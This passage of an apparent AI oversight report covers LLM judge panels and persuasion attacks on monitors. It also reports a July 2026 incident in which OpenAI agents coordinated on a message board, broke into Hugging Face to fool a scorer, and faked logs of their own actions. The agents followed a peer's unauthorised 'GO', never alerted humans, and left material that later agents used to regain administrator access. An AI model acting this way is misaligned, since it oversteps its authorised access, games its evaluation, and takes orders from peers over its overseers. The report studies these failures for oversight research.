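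Hiding the author's explanation from the judge has a drawback, because an honest explanation can help the judge understand good work. On the logic puzzles, judges that read the explanation rejected fewer correct solutions. A developer could hide the explanation and still keep some of this benefit by adding one critique from another model.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person questioning a single model let it argue at any length, but accept a claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of passing something false. If that chance is 20% and the checks fail independently, a false claim passes five checks about once in 3,000 attempts. It is difficult to find independent checks that a weak judge can carry out.

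### Using several unrelated judges

More judges help only as far as their errors differ. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate that they provide as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two different prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 came from three companies but had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4.

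Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the amount of independent information, but the larger panel was not always more accurate than three leading models from different companies. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models. On a harder set about safety, it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0%.

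Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why accuracy can matter more than variety. Suppose two judges wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering the share of false claims each judge accepts to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

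Those two correlations are averages within and between model families, which Gorbett and colleagues measured using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. Choosing judges from different families lowered joint errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, but raised them slightly with another. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

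Using different models seems more useful when judges have to resist an argument. AI agents have sometimes persuaded monitors to approve actions that broke the monitors' own rules. In *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring*, a fact-checker from another model family reduced such approvals by up to 45%, compared with 6% for a fact-checker that was a copy of the monitor. The copy may have helped less because it was persuaded by the same arguments.

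Discussion can also lead judges away from the right answer. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven judges, four starting with one general belief and three with the opposite. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 17% of the time, while minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it only 9% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11% and 28%, and discussion raised average accuracy from 58% to 64%. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. A developer with only copies of one model would do better to count their votes separately than to make them reach a consensus.

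### Asking for claims the judge can check

The successful debates usually gave the judge something specific to check. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, software checked every quotation against the story and showed the judge which ones were real. In those by Elasky and colleagues, a useful critic might supply an input on which the proposed program failed. The judge could work through that input even if it could not have written the program. Theoretical work on debate also relies on reducing a large claim to a smaller one that the judge can check.

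In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two stronger models start with different answers to an expert-level question and work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed. The models could change their answers along the way. Weaker judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

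Much of that gain may come from the stronger models rather than the judge. If the stronger models agree on an answer, the judge will usually accept it. Jiang and colleagues show that the result then depends mainly on how good those models are, and they assume that the models follow instructions. The method therefore suits an honest earlier system but offers little protection from two copies of that system that share an unwanted aim.

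A developer can sometimes expose errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two judges both accept both claims, they share an error that a developer would miss by checking only whether they agree. But the test doesn't catch a weak judge with a firm false belief, because accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one is consistent.

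### Comparing with known good work

The remaining design uses tasks whose answers people already know. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training worked best when a program checked the model's final answers against known ones. Having a judge choose between two solutions from the same model was no substitute. The model learned to exploit that judge faster than a judge that saw one solution at a time.

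Developers need a judge because they don't have the right answer to every task, but they can mix a few solved tasks into its work to measure how often it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find the mistakes that judges share and choose a voting method. In one test they used 100 examples labelled by people. Elasky and colleagues similarly suggest checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will test the critic's claims.

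Such a sample reveals common failures much more reliably than rare ones. The examples must resemble the work that the judge will see. They must also come from people or from a system unrelated to the one under review, because otherwise the developer may be measuring the judge against that system's own mistakes.

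## Influence between AI systems observed outside experiments

AI systems also influence one another outside experiments, when no researcher has arranged for one to see another's words or work. The best-documented case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, during a security test in which the company had meant to keep its agents apart.

### The July 2026 incident

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it, and the replies grew into a message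 board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what a group of AI agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

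The agents had already worked out how to produce the right hidden code for any task, so they didn't need Hugging Face for that. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they had.

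### How messages changed what agents did

Many of these agents deliberately influenced one another, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, having recognised that this would be unauthorised because its task covered only the assigned software. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!"

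The second agent had no power to authorise anything. The first had judged the action correctly on its own and then deferred to a peer, as models in the vigilance study followed advice that they rated as harmful. Another agent followed its peers without being ordered to. It noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents also pressed one another to give up their chances of success. Some experiments on the scorer could make an agent fail its task, so coordinators recruited volunteers, often agents with little computing budget left. One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. Other agents urged it to "sacrifice", and it decided that this was "rational". Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off. Under pressure to keep its word, it reasoned that "continuity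 and fairness says go", though the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

The most influential messages may have been ordinary working notes. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent decided it didn't need to inspect one part of the system because its predecessor already had. It also received the mistaken claim about the scorer, and made fooling the scorer its main project. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to it.

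Most agents joined the attack because it looked useful. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
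| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the timing also suggests that news of success mattered more than orders. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent showed that a first step worked.

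### Which ideas spread

Ready-made code seems to have helped one idea spread between AI agents. Several agents had apparently found ways to fake parts of the record of their own actions, but their methods did not spread. Another agent then posted code that others could reuse, and many tried it. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, and these entries all appeared to be small tests.

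The group also corrected some of its mistakes. When an agent wrongly predicted a wave of system restarts, others soon pointed out the error. When a risky experiment seemed to have ended one agent's run for good, others warned against repeating it. But the agents kept their false belief about the scorer, which was much harder to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents also began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them. Nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature could show which agent sent an order but not whether that agent had the right to give it.

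### Agents that objected

Some agents refused to take part. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face and reasoned that this was "clearly unethical" and "We won't." OpenAI describes such agents as having "walked away" and says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither OpenAI's post nor the independent investigation covers the later runs of the agents that left.

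Others objected to one step and continued with the rest. One agent could have deleted or restarted some of Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using access it had no right to. Another proposed emailing the owner of a data set to ask for access. Worried that this would be manipulative, it asked the board for consent or a veto. A different agent vetoed the email because it would deceive the owner, and the one that proposed it appears to have complied. The agent that vetoed the email had the same name as the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

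No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns with the board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

At Anthropic, one agent's objection in a shared notebook led its whole group to stop work. The objections at OpenAI changed some tactics but did not stop the attack. An agent can keep its own judgement by leaving quietly, but this gives the others little reason to reconsider.

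### Whether a stronger model led

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model drove the main attack. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of its methods and copied some private data.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the internal model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents. The incident is therefore not a clear case of a stronger model leading a weaker one. Most leaders would probably have come from the internal model even if the two models were equally capable, because 19 out of 20 agents ran on it. Most of the influence must also have passed between copies of the same model. The agent that coordinated much of the early work had an advantage in time and inherited information,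 which need not reflect greater ability.

### What earlier agents left behind

On July 19, agents based on another internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training. The material helped the later agents do what they were already trying to do, so the earlier agents did not have to persuade them of anything. It is unclear which group of agents ran on the more capable model.

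Deleting the agents' messages did not stop them from writing more. Agents had been using a message board during training since May. OpenAI wiped it in early July while repairing the software that held it, but its incident leaders had not understood what the board was. Agents built a new one soon after testing resumed.

OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had become much more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It believes the behaviour grew out of training agents to collaborate. In Vaid's experiments, an empty record strongly protected newcomers from copying a cheat, but it offers less protection to a model that has already learned in training to look for other agents and work with them.

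### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The agents had a motive to cheat before they had any contact with one another. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Their training in collaboration may also have led them to treat messages from peers as legitimate instructions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how much the prompt's wording contributed.

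The participation figures are also a poor measure of how often agents give way to their peers. The figure of more than 90% covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Tens of thousands of other agents never joined the board, and many of them probably never found it. There was also no comparison group with the same impossible tasks but no messages.

A newcomer with different instructions might have resisted. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Those tests didn't measure responses to other agents, so they don't show whether the models would also have resisted a peer's "GO". The incident provides even less evidence about models from other companies, since none took part.

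OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task even when they meet "persuasive peers". Monitoring models' reasoning does not depend on any agent being willing to object, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Monitors that read such reasoning may be open to influence too. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project. They warn that their own account may therefore be too charitable to the agents. The agents had not written their reasoning to win over an investigator, so the influence was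 apparently unintended.

### Models that give another model's name

More ordinary evidence comes from asking models who they are. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of the 102 models tested identified themselves as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3 said it was ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

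*Who do LLMs self-identify as* surveyed 190 models and found that about 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The 60% figure depends heavily on how many questions the researchers ask each model. A model that gives the wrong name 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers.

Models showed a similar pattern when tested under pressure. In *Just Ask* (2026), which used AI agents to extract other models' hidden instructions, 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), the models that misstated their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

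These surveys cannot show where a model learned the wrong name. A company may have trained it on another model's answers, or on web pages that happened to include conversations with ChatGPT. The wrong name also isn't always that of a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one Chinese prompt by saying it was ChatGPT and another by saying it was DeepSeek.

The connection to training is clearest for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which users report calls itself Claude. According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Anthropic reports that Moonshot distilled millions of exchanges from Claude. If so, a newer model took on an older model's name, presumably without anyone intending it.

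Even this case is complicated, because K3 can produce the dated version labels that software uses for Claude models when testers supply the start of its answer. The real Claude models never use these labels to describe themselves, so K3 may have learned them from other text, such as computer code.

*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* shows that fine-tuning on another model's answers can be enough to change which model a system identifies as. Researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and discarded any that mentioned a model or a company. Open models fine-tuned on the rest often began to identify as GPT or Claude. Even ordinary prose has a recognisable style, and a model already trained on a lot of Claude's text may associate that style with the name.

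A wrong name does little harm by itself, and a developer can state the right one in the system prompt. It matters more whether K3 learned some of Claude's values or habits along with its name, which is still an open question. Asking K3 would not settle this, because its answer would come from the same training.

### What happened on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) concludes that the viral stories about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The network attracted worldwide attention in early 2026, when its agents appeared to develop consciousness, start religions and declare hostility to humanity. If the agents had done this by themselves, it would have been a striking example of ideas spreading among AI systems.

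Li's method relies on the timing of posts. The software behind many of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, while people prompt them irregularly. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 29, 30 and 31 minutes give about 0.03, while gaps of 5, 10 and 75 minutes give about 1.1. A low value suggests that the agent was running by itself.

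Over 14 days, this method classified only 15.3% of active agents as autonomous. People did not necessarily write everything posted by the other 84.7%, because the timing of a post doesn't show who chose its words. An agent would also look autonomous if a person told it to promote a religion and then left it to post on schedule.

Another study found little sign that the agents grew more alike, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void of bloated bot traffic*. The network as a whole soon settled on a stable set of topics, but the average similarity between individual posts stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the closest possible match. Thousands of posts did promote tokens resembling joke cryptocurrencies, which the researchers took as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when they have an incentive.

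Similarity between posts is only a rough measure of influence, since an agent can adopt an idea and express it in its own words. But the result fits the mind virus experiments, in which messages largely failed to spread on a simulated social network. Researchers who study Moltbook from outside generally cannot see which model runs each account, so they cannot tell whether stronger agents had more influence than weaker ones.
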